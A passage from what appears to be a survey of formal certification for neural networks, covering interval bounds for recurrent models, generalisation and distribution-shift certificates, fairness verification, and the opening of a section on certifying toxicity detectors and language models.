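Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size. IBP can bound this state with a constant amount of computation per token, but small errors may build up over a long text. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) analysed which recurrences avoid this.

In Mamba, a sequence model often proposed as an alternative to transformers, and in the simplified recurrent network minGRU, each entry h of the state follows

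h ← a·h + u,

where the decay a lies between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on recent tokens. If a is fixed and the interval for u has half-width s, the half-width r of the state becomes a·r + s at each step and approaches s/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and s = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for a text of any length. Multiplying an interval by a non-negative number and adding an independent interval are both exact operations, so the recurrence adds no looseness. Xie and Alanwar proved that the best possible interval step also stays exact when a varies within an interval. Looseness can still enter when IBP computes the intervals for a and u.

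Some other models, such as the complex version of S4D, rotate their state. Xie and Alanwar give the example

h ← U·h + b·x, with U = 0.6 × [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and b = [1/2, 1/2].

U rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. If every x lies in [−ε, ε], the true state never gets longer than about 4.7ε. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, so IBP multiplies the half-widths by 1.2 at each step. After 100 tokens, the half-widths are about 200 million times ε. Disks avoid this growth because a rotated disk is still a disk. For recurrences with fixed rotations, disks overestimate the radius of the reachable set by at most a factor of π/2.

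Older LSTM and GRU networks use gates that depend on the previous state. Their true state can contract while the IBP intervals grow, because effects with opposite signs cancel in the network but add up in IBP. Xie and Alanwar constructed a contracting LSTM with two hidden units whose intervals approach a width of at least 0.94, however small the perturbation.

Experiments on small models that classify film reviews mostly agreed with this analysis. For models with non-negative decays, increasing the preceding context from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed the median looseness by factors of only 0.69 to 1.06. For models with rotating states, the bounds overflowed numerically on almost every document from 1,024 tokens on. In LSTMs and GRUs, IBP certified no predictions when the perturbed token was 128 or more tokens back. Without certified training, the bounds for non-negative decays were finite but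 still 508 to 178,000 times too loose.

Certified training on short texts can also hide problems that appear in long ones. In Mamba and minGRU, the amount added to a state entry at each step shrinks in proportion to 1 − a, where a is the fraction of the old state that is kept. Suppose a = 0.9999 and each token adds 1 − a to the half-width of the entry's bounds. The half-width is only about 0.05 after 512 tokens, but it approaches 1 as the text grows. Training on 512-token documents can therefore reduce the loss by moving a closer to 1, so that the entry changes more slowly, without making the model robust over longer texts.

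Xie and Alanwar added a loss that covers any number of repetitions of a context passage and limited how slowly the state can decay. With these changes, minGRU models reached 83.7% clean accuracy and had certificates against synonym substitutions for every number of repetitions on 72.2% of documents. Mamba kept nearly all its certificates as the context grew, but its clean accuracy was below 78% in two of three training runs. Part of this robustness comes from forgetting, since after 4,096 further tokens the state of these models contained no detectable trace of the document.

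## Certificates of accuracy under distribution shift

The survey's third direction extends certificates from single predictions to other properties, such as a model's accuracy on data that differ from its test set. A certificate of accuracy under distribution shift bounds the model's error rate on every distribution within a fixed distance of the original, whereas a robustness certificate covers limited changes to each input.

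### Two kinds of generalisation certificate

The term "generalisation certificate" can also mean a bound on error for new data from the same distribution as the training data. The counting bound discussed earlier is one example, but it weakens as the number of bits needed to describe a network grows. Compression bounds instead use a shorter description of the trained model. They are PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalise a model more heavily the less probable it was under a distribution fixed before training.

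*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress of non-vacuous bounds, meaning bounds tight enough to be informative. The first, from 2017, covered a small MNIST network, and by 2022 there was a 40.9% error bound for an ImageNet network. Such bounds now reach language models with billions of weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models fine-tuned on tasks with automatically checked answers. If C is the number of bits needed to describe the change in weights, m the number of training prompts and k the number of sampled answers per prompt, then with probability at least 1 − δ

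true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With a 100-bit change, 10,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and many answers per prompt, the penalty is about 6.4 percentage points. To make C this small, Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, then trained a student with very few trainable parameters to imitate it, and rounded those parameters. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The theorem assumes the original model was fixed before the prompts were drawn, so it does not apply if that model was trained on them.

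The compression bounds for language models in *Requential Coding* (2026) tighten as the models grow, but none of them covers data from a different distribution.

### Three ways to measure a shift

Let P be the original distribution and Q the new one, with densities p and q. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The squared Hellinger distance is

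H² = 1 − ∫√(pq),

which is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one must move the data from P to turn them into data from Q.

Suppose every input is at 0 under P and at 0.01 under Q. The distributions do not overlap, so the total variation and Hellinger distances are both 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. If instead 1% of the inputs move from 0 to 100, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.005, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.

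Misclassification is an event, so the error rate can change by at most the total variation distance, which is at most √(H²(2 − H²)). For a classifier with 5% error and H² = 0.01, this bound is about 0.141, so the error on Q is at most about 19.1%.

### A Hellinger bound for black-box models

This bound can be improved, because a Hellinger distance of this size allows the probability of a rare event to change less than that of a common one. A probability can change by 14.1 points only if it is near one half, for example by rising from 43% to 57%.

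Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, proved a bound that takes this into account. Let the loss lie between 0 and M, with mean μ and variance v under P. If the Hellinger distance is at most ρ, and ρ is not too large, then

mean loss under Q ≤ μ + 2(1 − ρ²)√(sv) + s(M − μ − v/(M − μ)), where s = ρ²(2 − ρ²).

The proof treats √p and √q as unit vectors with inner product 1 − H², so the Hellinger distance determines the angle between them. The bound on the error rate is equivalent to adding two angles. If sin²a is the original error and cos b = 1 − ρ², the error under Q is at most sin²(a + b). In the example, a is 12.9° and b is 8.1°, which gives a bound of 12.9%.

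No tighter bound is possible from the error rate and the Hellinger distance alone. If misclassified inputs become 2.58 times as common and all others 0.917 times as common, H² is 0.01 and the error is exactly 12.9%. The table gives the bounds for other distances.

| H² | 5% error, total variation bound | 5% error, Hellinger bound | 20% error, Hellinger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
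| 0.01 | 19.1% | 12.9% | 32.4% |
| 0.05 | 36.2% | 26.7% | 49.6% |
| 0.1 | 48.6% | 39.2% | 62.8% |

The method needs only the losses on a sample from P, so it works for any architecture. A finite-sample version accounts for errors in the estimated mean and variance. Weber and colleagues used it to compute certificates that hold with 99% confidence for large image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on reviews and sentence pairs. They were the first to obtain non-vacuous certificates of this kind for ImageNet.

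The tightness of the bound depends on the shift. In one experiment, the training images showed the digits 0–4 in green and 5–9 in red, and the test images had the colours swapped. If a share f of the new images has swapped colours, H² is 1 − √(1 − f), and the error bound for a classifier with no errors on the original images is f. A classifier that relies entirely on colour misclassifies that share, so the bound is exact in this case.

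The bound can be loose for shifts that affect only the class frequencies. Take a classifier with 5% error on ten equally common classes. If one class disappears, H² is about 0.051 and the bound is 27.1%, but the true error cannot exceed 5.6%. If instead an unknown class makes up 10% of the new data and the rest keeps its original distribution, H² and the bound are the same as in the first case, but the true error is 14.5%. The bound is loose because the certificate must cover every shift of the same size, including the much worse one that makes misclassified inputs more common in all classes.

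### A dual bound over Wasserstein balls

A new camera that slightly brightens every image may produce no image that the old camera could have produced. The Hellinger distance is then 1, and the bound above is useless, although the Wasserstein distance may be small.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bounded the average loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of P. They measured movement by a cost c(z, z₀), usually the squared ℓ2 distance, and did not allow labels to change. For a penalty γ ≥ 0, let

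φ(z₀) = maximum over z of ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀).

Here φ(z₀) is the highest value an adversary can reach by moving z₀, counting the loss minus γ times the transport cost. The worst average loss over the ball equals the minimum, over all γ ≥ 0, of γρ plus the average of φ under P. Any γ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on the worst average loss.

For example, suppose each input is a number z and the loss is z. Then φ(z₀) = z₀ + 1/(4γ), and for ρ = 0.04 the bound exceeds the original average loss by 0.04γ + 1/(4γ). This excess is smallest at γ = 2.5, where it equals 0.2. The bound is then exact, because increasing every input by 0.2 gives a mean squared change of 0.04, which ρ allows, and raises the average loss by 0.2.

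Computing φ for a neural network means maximising a complicated function. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant L and γ is at least L, the penalty makes this function concave, and gradient ascent finds the maximum. ReLU networks have kinks, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth activations. A large γ makes the maximum easy to find but loosens the bound for large shifts.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional synthetic data and on MNIST. On the synthetic data, the certificate was almost tight near the shift size targeted in training. On MNIST, the function was concave for only 98% of the training images at the chosen γ, so gradient ascent might have missed the maximum for the rest. The plotted certificates omit a statistical error term that grows with the number of weights, and the researchers warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use.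 Evaluating a finished network on held-out data avoids that error term, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average of φ when γ is fixed in advance.

The certificate also bounds a smooth training loss rather than the error rate. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) examines the mismatch between such losses and classification error over Wasserstein balls.

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with the Wasserstein certificate on two overlapping Gaussian classes, shifting every point by the same vector. The Wasserstein certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and loosened as the network became wider or deeper. But Gaussian data favour the Hellinger bound, because the original and shifted distributions overlap. A shift of 0.28 standard deviations gives H² = 0.01, whereas the same shift of data concentrated at a few separate points gives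 H² = 1.

### From certificates for inputs to certificates for distributions

Ordinary robustness certificates also give bounds over Wasserstein balls. If inputs move by ε on average, at most a share ε/r of them can move by more than r. All others keep their correct predictions if these have certificates at radius r. Therefore

error under Q ≤ certified risk at radius r + ε/r.

The best LipNeXt network in the earlier comparison has 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255. Suppose an adversary can move some images far and leave others unchanged, as long as the average ℓ2 distance is at most 0.01. At most 7.1% of the images can then move further than the certified radius, so accuracy stays at or above 74.6%, apart from sampling error.

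Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, extended randomized smoothing to distributions without certifying individual inputs. Their classifier labels a single randomly altered copy of each input, with no majority vote. Let ψ(d) be a concave, increasing function that bounds the total variation distance between the random copies of two inputs at distance d. If the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is at most ε, then

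|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ ψ(ε).

The proof pairs each original input with a shifted one. If the two inputs are a distance d apart, their probabilities of a correct answer differ by at most ψ(d). Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and an average distance of 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8.0 percentage points.

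Besides measuring distance in pixel values, Kumar and colleagues measured it by the size of a change in colour balance, hue, or brightness and saturation. The theorem then covers only shifts made of the chosen transformation, and applying the transformation twice must have the same effect as applying it once with the sum of the two settings.

On CIFAR-10, rotating all hues by a random angle gave a certified accuracy of 87.9% under hue shifts of any size. After a fully random rotation, an image and its hue-shifted version have the same distribution, so ψ is zero. For changes in colour balance, keeping one random colour channel and rescaling it gave 87.1%, also for shifts of any size. Certifying the whole distribution with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. The accuracies are this high because the randomisation removes the information that the shift alters. The certificates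 do not cover changes such as a sunset, which does more than shift every pixel's hue by the same angle.

### What happens to the labels

All these Wasserstein bounds assume that each input keeps its label when it moves. The class frequencies must therefore stay the same, so the bounds do not cover changes such as a disease becoming more common among patients. The Hellinger bound does cover such changes.

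Assuming that labels move with their inputs also differs from assuming covariate shift, which usually means that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that under covariate shift the error rises by at most the Wasserstein distance times a Lipschitz bound, which a neural network verifier can supply. The proof compares the losses at two inputs as if they had the same label, so the result holds if labels move with the inputs, but not under covariate shift in general. For example, suppose 99% of inputs are at −0.1 with label 0, 1% are at 0.1 with label 1, and the model always returns 0. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 and its error is 1%. If all new inputs are at 0.1, the label of each input is unchanged, but the error is 100% and the bound still gives 1%.

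### The unknown distance

The main objection to these certificates is that nobody knows the distance to the future distribution. No data from that distribution are available before deployment, and the distance is hard to estimate even afterwards. The empirical distribution of any finite sample has a Hellinger distance of 1 from every continuous distribution, so the distance can't be estimated by comparing the sample directly with a density. Weber and colleagues describe estimating this distance from data as a largely open problem.

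Wasserstein distances can be estimated from samples, but the error may shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much data when d = 20, and 10⁹²⁵ times as much for CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072. Real images have fewer effective dimensions than pixel values, but nobody knows how many in advance.

Labelled data from the new distribution would remove the need for the distance. Zhu and colleagues point out that the compression penalty also disappears, provided nobody used these data to choose the model. With 1,000 labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives the new accuracy to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Certificates based on distance are therefore most useful when labels are unavailable. But they still need some assumption about labels, because one cannot tell from unlabelled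 data whether the correct label for a given input has changed.

One option is to treat the distance as a specification of how much shift is acceptable. If a classifier has 5% error and its users can tolerate 10%, the Hellinger bound allows a squared Hellinger distance H² of up to 0.0046. For two classes, this corresponds to a change in frequencies from 50:50 to about 60:40, and a user can judge whether a larger change is likely. It is much harder to judge whether photographs from a new hospital or camera lie within the same distance.

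Another reply is to certify only shifts of known size. Kumar and colleagues did this for "unlearnable" datasets, whose owners add small perturbations to images so that networks trained on them fail on clean ones. The limit on the perturbations also bounds the Wasserstein distance between the clean and altered images, so accuracy on the altered images gives a guarantee for clean ones. If only the class frequencies change, one can calculate the Hellinger distance from the old and new frequencies. But anyone who knows the new frequencies can use them to weight the error rate for each class and get the exact error, so they don't need a certificate.

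A third approach tests a property of the new inputs instead of estimating a distance. The algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) checks whether the moments of unlabelled test inputs (averages of products of their values) are close to those of a reference distribution. If they are, few test inputs can lie outside the region where a polynomial approximates the network well, which leads to a bound on the error. Images with 3,072 values have about 3.7 trillion moments up to degree four, so checking them all is impractical.

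## Certificates of fairness

A model can have high accuracy over a whole population while making much worse decisions for one group. A fairness certificate therefore compares the model's outputs for different people or groups. Some certificates closely resemble robustness proofs but consider similar people instead of slightly altered images. Others extend the bounds for shifted distributions.

### Individual, counterfactual and group fairness

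A protected attribute is one that should not affect a decision, such as sex or race. Individual fairness requires similar people to get the same output, where "similar" might mean that they differ in race and by at most five years in age. Counterfactual fairness, in its narrow sense, is the special case in which only the protected attribute may differ. Many papers on verification also call this special case individual fairness. Wider versions of counterfactual fairness use a causal model to work out what else about the person would have been different if the protected attribute had been.

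Group fairness compares rates of positive decisions across groups. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in every group. Equalized odds requires that share to be equal across groups among people with the same true label, for example among borrowers who would repay a loan and, separately, among those who would not.

Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in group A earn over $30,000, but 20 of 100 in group B do. A lender that approves only the applicants above this income ignores the group, so the rule is counterfactually fair. The rule violates demographic parity because it approves 60% of one group and 20% of the other. It also violates individual fairness if incomes within $1,000 of each other count as similar, since it rejects someone with $29,800 and approves someone with $30,200. If the lender instead approves the higher-earning half of group A and the lower-earning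 half of group B, demographic parity holds. But an applicant who earns more than both groups' medians would get a loan in group A and be rejected in group B, so this rule is not counterfactually fair.

Individual fairness for everyone is a very strict requirement. If people up to five years apart in age must get the same output, then a 30-year-old must match a 35-year-old, who must match a 40-year-old, and so on, so the model must ignore age entirely. Researchers therefore often try to certify each person in a dataset and report the share for whom the proof succeeds.

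### Joining two copies of a network

For a given person, individual fairness is a robustness property whose perturbation set contains all similar people, so ordinary verifiers can prove it. Proving it for every possible person is harder. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) points out that a robustness proof fixes one input and searches around it, whereas here the two similar people being compared can both vary. If a robustness verifier were given the whole input space as its perturbation set, it would instead have to prove that the network makes the same decision about everyone.

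The usual solution is to join two copies of the network with the same weights, and give x to one copy and x′ to the other. If a positive score f means approval, the verifier searches for a pair with

f(x) > 0, f(x′) < 0, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every unprotected attribute i.

If no such pair exists, the network is counterfactually fair for all inputs. Replacing the equality xᵢ = x′ᵢ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ gives individual fairness. If the original network has n ReLUs, the joint network has 2n, so the number of possible phase combinations rises from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ.

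Joining the copies also creates a new source of loose bounds. Let f(x, a) = x + 0.1a − 0.5, where x lies between 0 and 1 and the protected attribute a is 0 or 1. Switching a from 0 to 1 always raises the score by 0.1. IBP bounds the two scores by [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.4, 0.6], and their difference by [−0.9, 1.1], because it does not use the fact that both copies receive the same x. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) ran α,β-CROWN on two joined copies. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

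Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating properties to verifiers, could not express a property that applies the same network twice. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a new version that supports several networks and several applications of one network. This makes properties that apply a network twice easier to state and share, but does not make them easier to prove. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 verification competition came with a specification in the new language, and that the tools could handle most of them.

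### From a linear score to trained networks

Consider a lender that approves applicants whose score s is at least 0.5, where

s = g + 0.1a.

Here g summarises the unprotected attributes and a is again 0 or 1. Switching a moves the score by 0.1, so every applicant whose score is more than 0.1 from the threshold has a certificate of counterfactual fairness. If g is uniform between 0 and 1, this covers 80% of applicants.

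A verifier that also tracks the direction of the change can certify 90% of applicants, because only those with g between 0.4 and 0.5 get different decisions depending on a. For example, an applicant with a = 0 and a score of 0.55 is already above the threshold, and switching a can only raise the score.

For individual fairness, suppose g may also differ by up to t between similar people. The simple certificate then requires a distance of more than 0.1 + t from the threshold. With t = 0.1, the certified share drops from 80% to 60%.

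Tumlin and colleagues observed the same decline in networks trained on the Adult Census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The small network in the table has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50. A radius of zero corresponds to counterfactual fairness.

| Radius for other attributes | Verified, small | Time per person, small | Verified, medium | Time per person, medium |
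|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 s | 86% | 2.64 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

The low figures at radius 0.10 are not by themselves evidence of discrimination. Even if the linear score ignored *a*, a tolerance of t would leave a share 2t of applicants without a certificate, because any useful classifier has a decision boundary and applicants too close to it cannot be certified.

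### Proofs over the whole input space

Some verifiers examine every possible applicant instead of a sample. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) work backwards from each decision to the inputs that produce it. Suppose a network rejects requests for more than 10,000 from people over 60 and approves all others. If we ignore age, the rejected requests are all above 10,000, while the approved ones can be any size. The two ranges overlap above 10,000, so the decision depends on age there.

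To keep the computation manageable, their tool first splits the input space along the unprotected attributes until few enough ReLUs in each part have an undetermined phase. It analyses these parts in parallel and skips any that would need too many splits. On the Adult data, it covered the whole input space for a network with 10 hidden neurons, but at most 37% for one with 40, in runs of up to 13 hours. Queries about smaller regions were easier, and for a network with 320 hidden neurons, the tool covered 98% of a region that made up about 1% of the input space.

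Urban and colleagues also found that training can introduce unfairness that is absent from the data. They altered a German credit dataset so that people who differed only in age had the same label. For loans above €1,000, networks trained on these data still made age-dependent decisions on a median of 6.7% of the input space. When the researchers gave bad credit ratings to some older applicants for such loans, the median rose to 23.4%.

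Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, also splits the input space. In each part it prunes the neurons that are always inactive, then passes two copies of the smaller network to a logic solver. They tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 and left six undecided. With an hour per network and finer splitting, it found violations in three of those six. Fairify did not prove any network fair over the whole input space. Without splitting and pruning, the same solver settled only one network within 30 hours.

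However, a single violation can matter little in practice. One reported counterexample is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. FairQuant therefore measures what share of the input space is provably fair. For each part of the space, it bounds the scores of the two groups separately, using intervals that track how neurons depend on the inputs. If both groups always get the same label, the part is fair. Otherwise, the tool splits the part further, unless the labels always differ or it reaches a limit.

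Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring network whose inputs are gender, one of five interview scores and one of six lengths of experience. Thirty pairs of applicants differ only in gender. The first split proves fairness for the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and the next adds the six pairs with a score of 3, so at least 60% of the pairs are fair. Kim and colleagues report that, on real datasets, FairQuant often finished in seconds where Fairify had certified little or nothing after 30 minutes. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes another method that measures the extent of a violation after finding one.

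These percentages are shares of possible profiles, and real applicants may be distributed very differently. In the German credit data, for example, loans of up to €1,000 occupy only 4% of the input space, regardless of how many people request them. Urban and colleagues' tool can weight the results by a known distribution.

### Training and repairing fair networks

A verifier can show that a network is unfair but does not make it fairer. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) train a network to be easier to certify by dividing it between two parties. A data producer trains an encoder that maps similar people to nearby points. For each person x, a solver then finds the largest ℓ∞ distance r between the encoding of x and that of anyone similar. A data consumer trains a classifier on the encodings and only has to prove that it is robust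 within radius r of the encoding of x. Together, the two results prove that everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x. The consumer does not need to know x or the similarity rule.

The table shows results for a rule that counts people as similar even if they differ in chosen categorical attributes and slightly in numerical ones. The encoders had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary | Certified, fair encoder | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair encoder |
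|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Compas | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low figure for Law School to the small weight they gave the fairness term in training. Some fair decisions also get no certificate, because the region of radius r contains points that do not correspond to any similar person. An encoder trained on the health data without the labels for five other prediction tasks still allowed certificates for 86% to 98% of people on those tasks.

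Images have no list of attributes to compare, so Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues use a generative model's internal representation to define which images are similar (*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, 2021). They report that their method raises certified individual fairness by up to 90%.

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim to make verification after training unnecessary. They start from a network that Fairify can prove fair. Such networks are easy to find if they need not be accurate, since even a constant output is fair. On six datasets, these proofs took between 2 and 38 minutes, and the starting networks were 56% to 76% accurate. During training, the method keeps a person's true protected attribute with probability

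e^γ/(e^γ + m − 1),

where m is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes another value at random. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the relevant weight updates average out to zero, and conclude that the network stays fair.

Their theorem, however, concerns the expected update, so it is weaker than a proof about the trained network. In the linear score above, suppose the weight on a starts at 0 and one training step moves it to 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. The expected weight is still 0, but both possible networks make unfair decisions about some applicants near the threshold. Zhang and Sun show that large deviations become less likely with more data, but even a small deviation can break strict fairness. Ruling this out would still require verifying the trained network.

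Repair methods start from a trained network and a set of people it treats unfairly. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) first use interval bounds to make the last hidden layer respond more uniformly to similar people. An optimiser then changes the final layer until it can prove that everyone similar to a person in the set gets the same decision. This step uses tighter bounds because loose ones would force unnecessarily large changes.

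The proof covers only the repair set and people similar to those in it. Ma and colleagues measured the effect more widely and found that unfairness fell by an average of 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% over the input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method.

### Group fairness in a changed population

Group fairness depends on how common different kinds of people are, so certifying it requires a distribution as well as a network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 branch-and-bound method that splits the input space and computes lower and upper bounds on the relevant probabilities. It also describes a distributional form of individual fairness, which bounds the probability of unfair treatment over a range of distributions defined by a Wasserstein distance.

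*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines how well a model would perform in a fairer population. It considers all populations within a Hellinger distance ρ of the original in which every group has the same base rates, meaning the same frequency of each true label. The certificate is an upper bound on the model's average loss in any of these populations.

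To compute it, they divide people into subpopulations by group s and true label y. Let p(s, y) be the original share of each subpopulation and e(s, y) the model's error rate on it. Equal base rates mean that label and group are independent, so the new shares have the form k(s)·r(y), where k(s) is the size of group s and r(y) the frequency of label y. If the people within each subpopulation stay the same, the certificate is the solution to

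maximise Σ k(s) r(y) e(s, y), subject to Σ √(p(s, y) k(s) r(y)) ≥ 1 − ρ².

This bound is exact. If the make-up of each subpopulation can also change, Kang and colleagues apply a Hellinger bound within each one, which gives a looser overall bound.

For example, suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 60% of A but only 40% of B repay their loans. The model's error rate is 5% throughout group A, 20% for people in B who repay and 10% for people in B who do not. Its overall error rate is 9.5%. The nearest population with equal repayment rates is at ρ² ≈ 0.005, so there is no fair population to certify below that distance. For ρ² = 0.02, the error in the worst fair population is about 12.0%, while the general Hellinger bound from the previous section gives 24.1%. Nearly all of this difference comes from the assumption that the people within each subpopulation stay the same.

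A bound on average error measures fairness only indirectly. A model that is wrong half the time in every subpopulation would get a poor certificate, although it treats the groups alike. In the example, the figure is 12.0% even though the error rate is 20% for people in B who repay. Separate bounds on each subpopulation are more directly linked to fairness. Kang and colleagues prove that if none of the error rates exceeds η, demographic parity and equalized odds both hold to within η in the new population. Here η is 20%, and the model approves 95% of those who would repay in A and 80% in B, a gap of 15 points.

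Kang and colleagues tested small networks on six datasets, comparing each certificate with the results on 30,000 randomly generated fair populations. The certificates were close to the worst of these results when the subpopulations stayed the same, and looser when the subpopulations could change.

### Similarity rules and proxies

A certificate of individual or counterfactual fairness depends on which people someone chooses to treat as similar, and a poor choice can make it worthless. Suppose the lender replaces a with z in the linear score, so that s = g + 0.1z, where z is 1 for certain postcodes. If 90% of people with a = 1 and 10% of people with a = 0 live there, z is a proxy for a. Changing a alone no longer affects the score, so every applicant has a certificate of counterfactual fairness. But among people with the same g, those with a = 1 still score 0.08 higher on average, which is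 80% of the original difference.

Urban and colleagues suggest treating a suspected proxy, such as a postcode, as a protected attribute, so that the analysis can detect decisions that depend on it. This requires knowing the proxies in advance, and several attributes that look harmless separately can together reveal a person's group. It also requires judging which influences are legitimate. Using their tool, Urban and colleagues found that predictions of reoffending depended on the number of earlier offences, which they regard as intended.

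Ruoss and colleagues write the similarity rule as a readable logical formula, so that a regulator can set it and others can criticise it. They acknowledge that even a careful regulator may unconsciously build bias into the rule, and that a model can satisfy individual fairness by treating everyone equally badly. Peychev and colleagues learn the rule for images from data, which avoids writing it by hand but makes the certificate depend on what the generative model has learned.

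Group fairness can expose a proxy that nobody has identified, because it compares outcomes regardless of which attributes produced them. In the postcode example, approval rates would differ between the groups if g had the same distribution in both. But a difference in rates can also come from g, as in the income example, and equal rates can hide discrimination, because unfair decisions against some members of each group can cancel out. Checking both kinds of fairness therefore reveals more than checking either alone.

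Even a good similarity rule does not account for bias in the training labels, since a network can treat similar people alike and still have learned from unfair past decisions. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses this by looking for a small set of changes to possibly biased labels that would alter the prediction for a given person.

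## Certificates about toxic output and bias in language models

Certificates about toxic text depend on someone's definition of toxicity, just as individual fairness depends on someone's rule for which people count as similar. Li, the survey's first author, still described certificates for language models as a future possibility, with some preliminary results, in *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025).

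### Toxicity has no formula

A verifier needs an exact property to prove, but nobody can write one for toxicity. Researchers therefore substitute something a computer can check, such as a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or a region of the vectors that a network uses to represent text. Each substitute misclassifies some answers. A word list, for example, flags an answer that quotes an insult in order to condemn it and misses an insult made of ordinary words. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) accepts any deterministic rule that reads a complete answer, including another language model acting as a judge, and notes that the guarantee is always relative to the chosen rule.

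Four different claims can all pass for a proof that a model is not toxic:

- A toxicity detector keeps its verdict when someone replaces words in a text with similar ones.
- A guardrail classifier, which screens the text going into or out of a language model, flags every point in some region of its representation space.
- A language model answers a given prompt with toxic text with at most a certain probability.
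- A language model is very unlikely to give particular off-topic answers, whatever the prompt.

The claims about detectors and guardrails concern programs that read text, so they do not limit what a language model writes.

### Keeping a verdict when words change

A sentence with ten replaceable words and 50 alternatives for each has about 10¹⁷ variants, too many to test one by one. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) cover them all with one proof. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Chen and colleagues trained the embeddings so that related words, such as "man" and "woman", lie close together, then froze them and trained a small transformer on top.

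For each sentence, a search finds the largest radius ε_max at which the prediction provably stays the same, even if every embedding in the sentence moves by up to ε_max in each coordinate. Let δ be the largest distance from a word of interest to any of its related words. If δ ≤ ε_max, no combination of replacements can change the prediction. The proof uses zonotopes, which are sets of the form

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1.

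Two neurons that depend on the same βⱼ stay linked, so zonotopes avoid some of the looseness of interval arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues tested networks on two tasks. One network read census records written out as sentences and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000, and the proof covered changes to gender terms. The other detected toxic comments. They calculated each certified share from 50 sentences.

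| Task | Transformer blocks | Test accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender terms | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Income, gender terms | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxicity, toxic terms | 3 | 95% | 50% |

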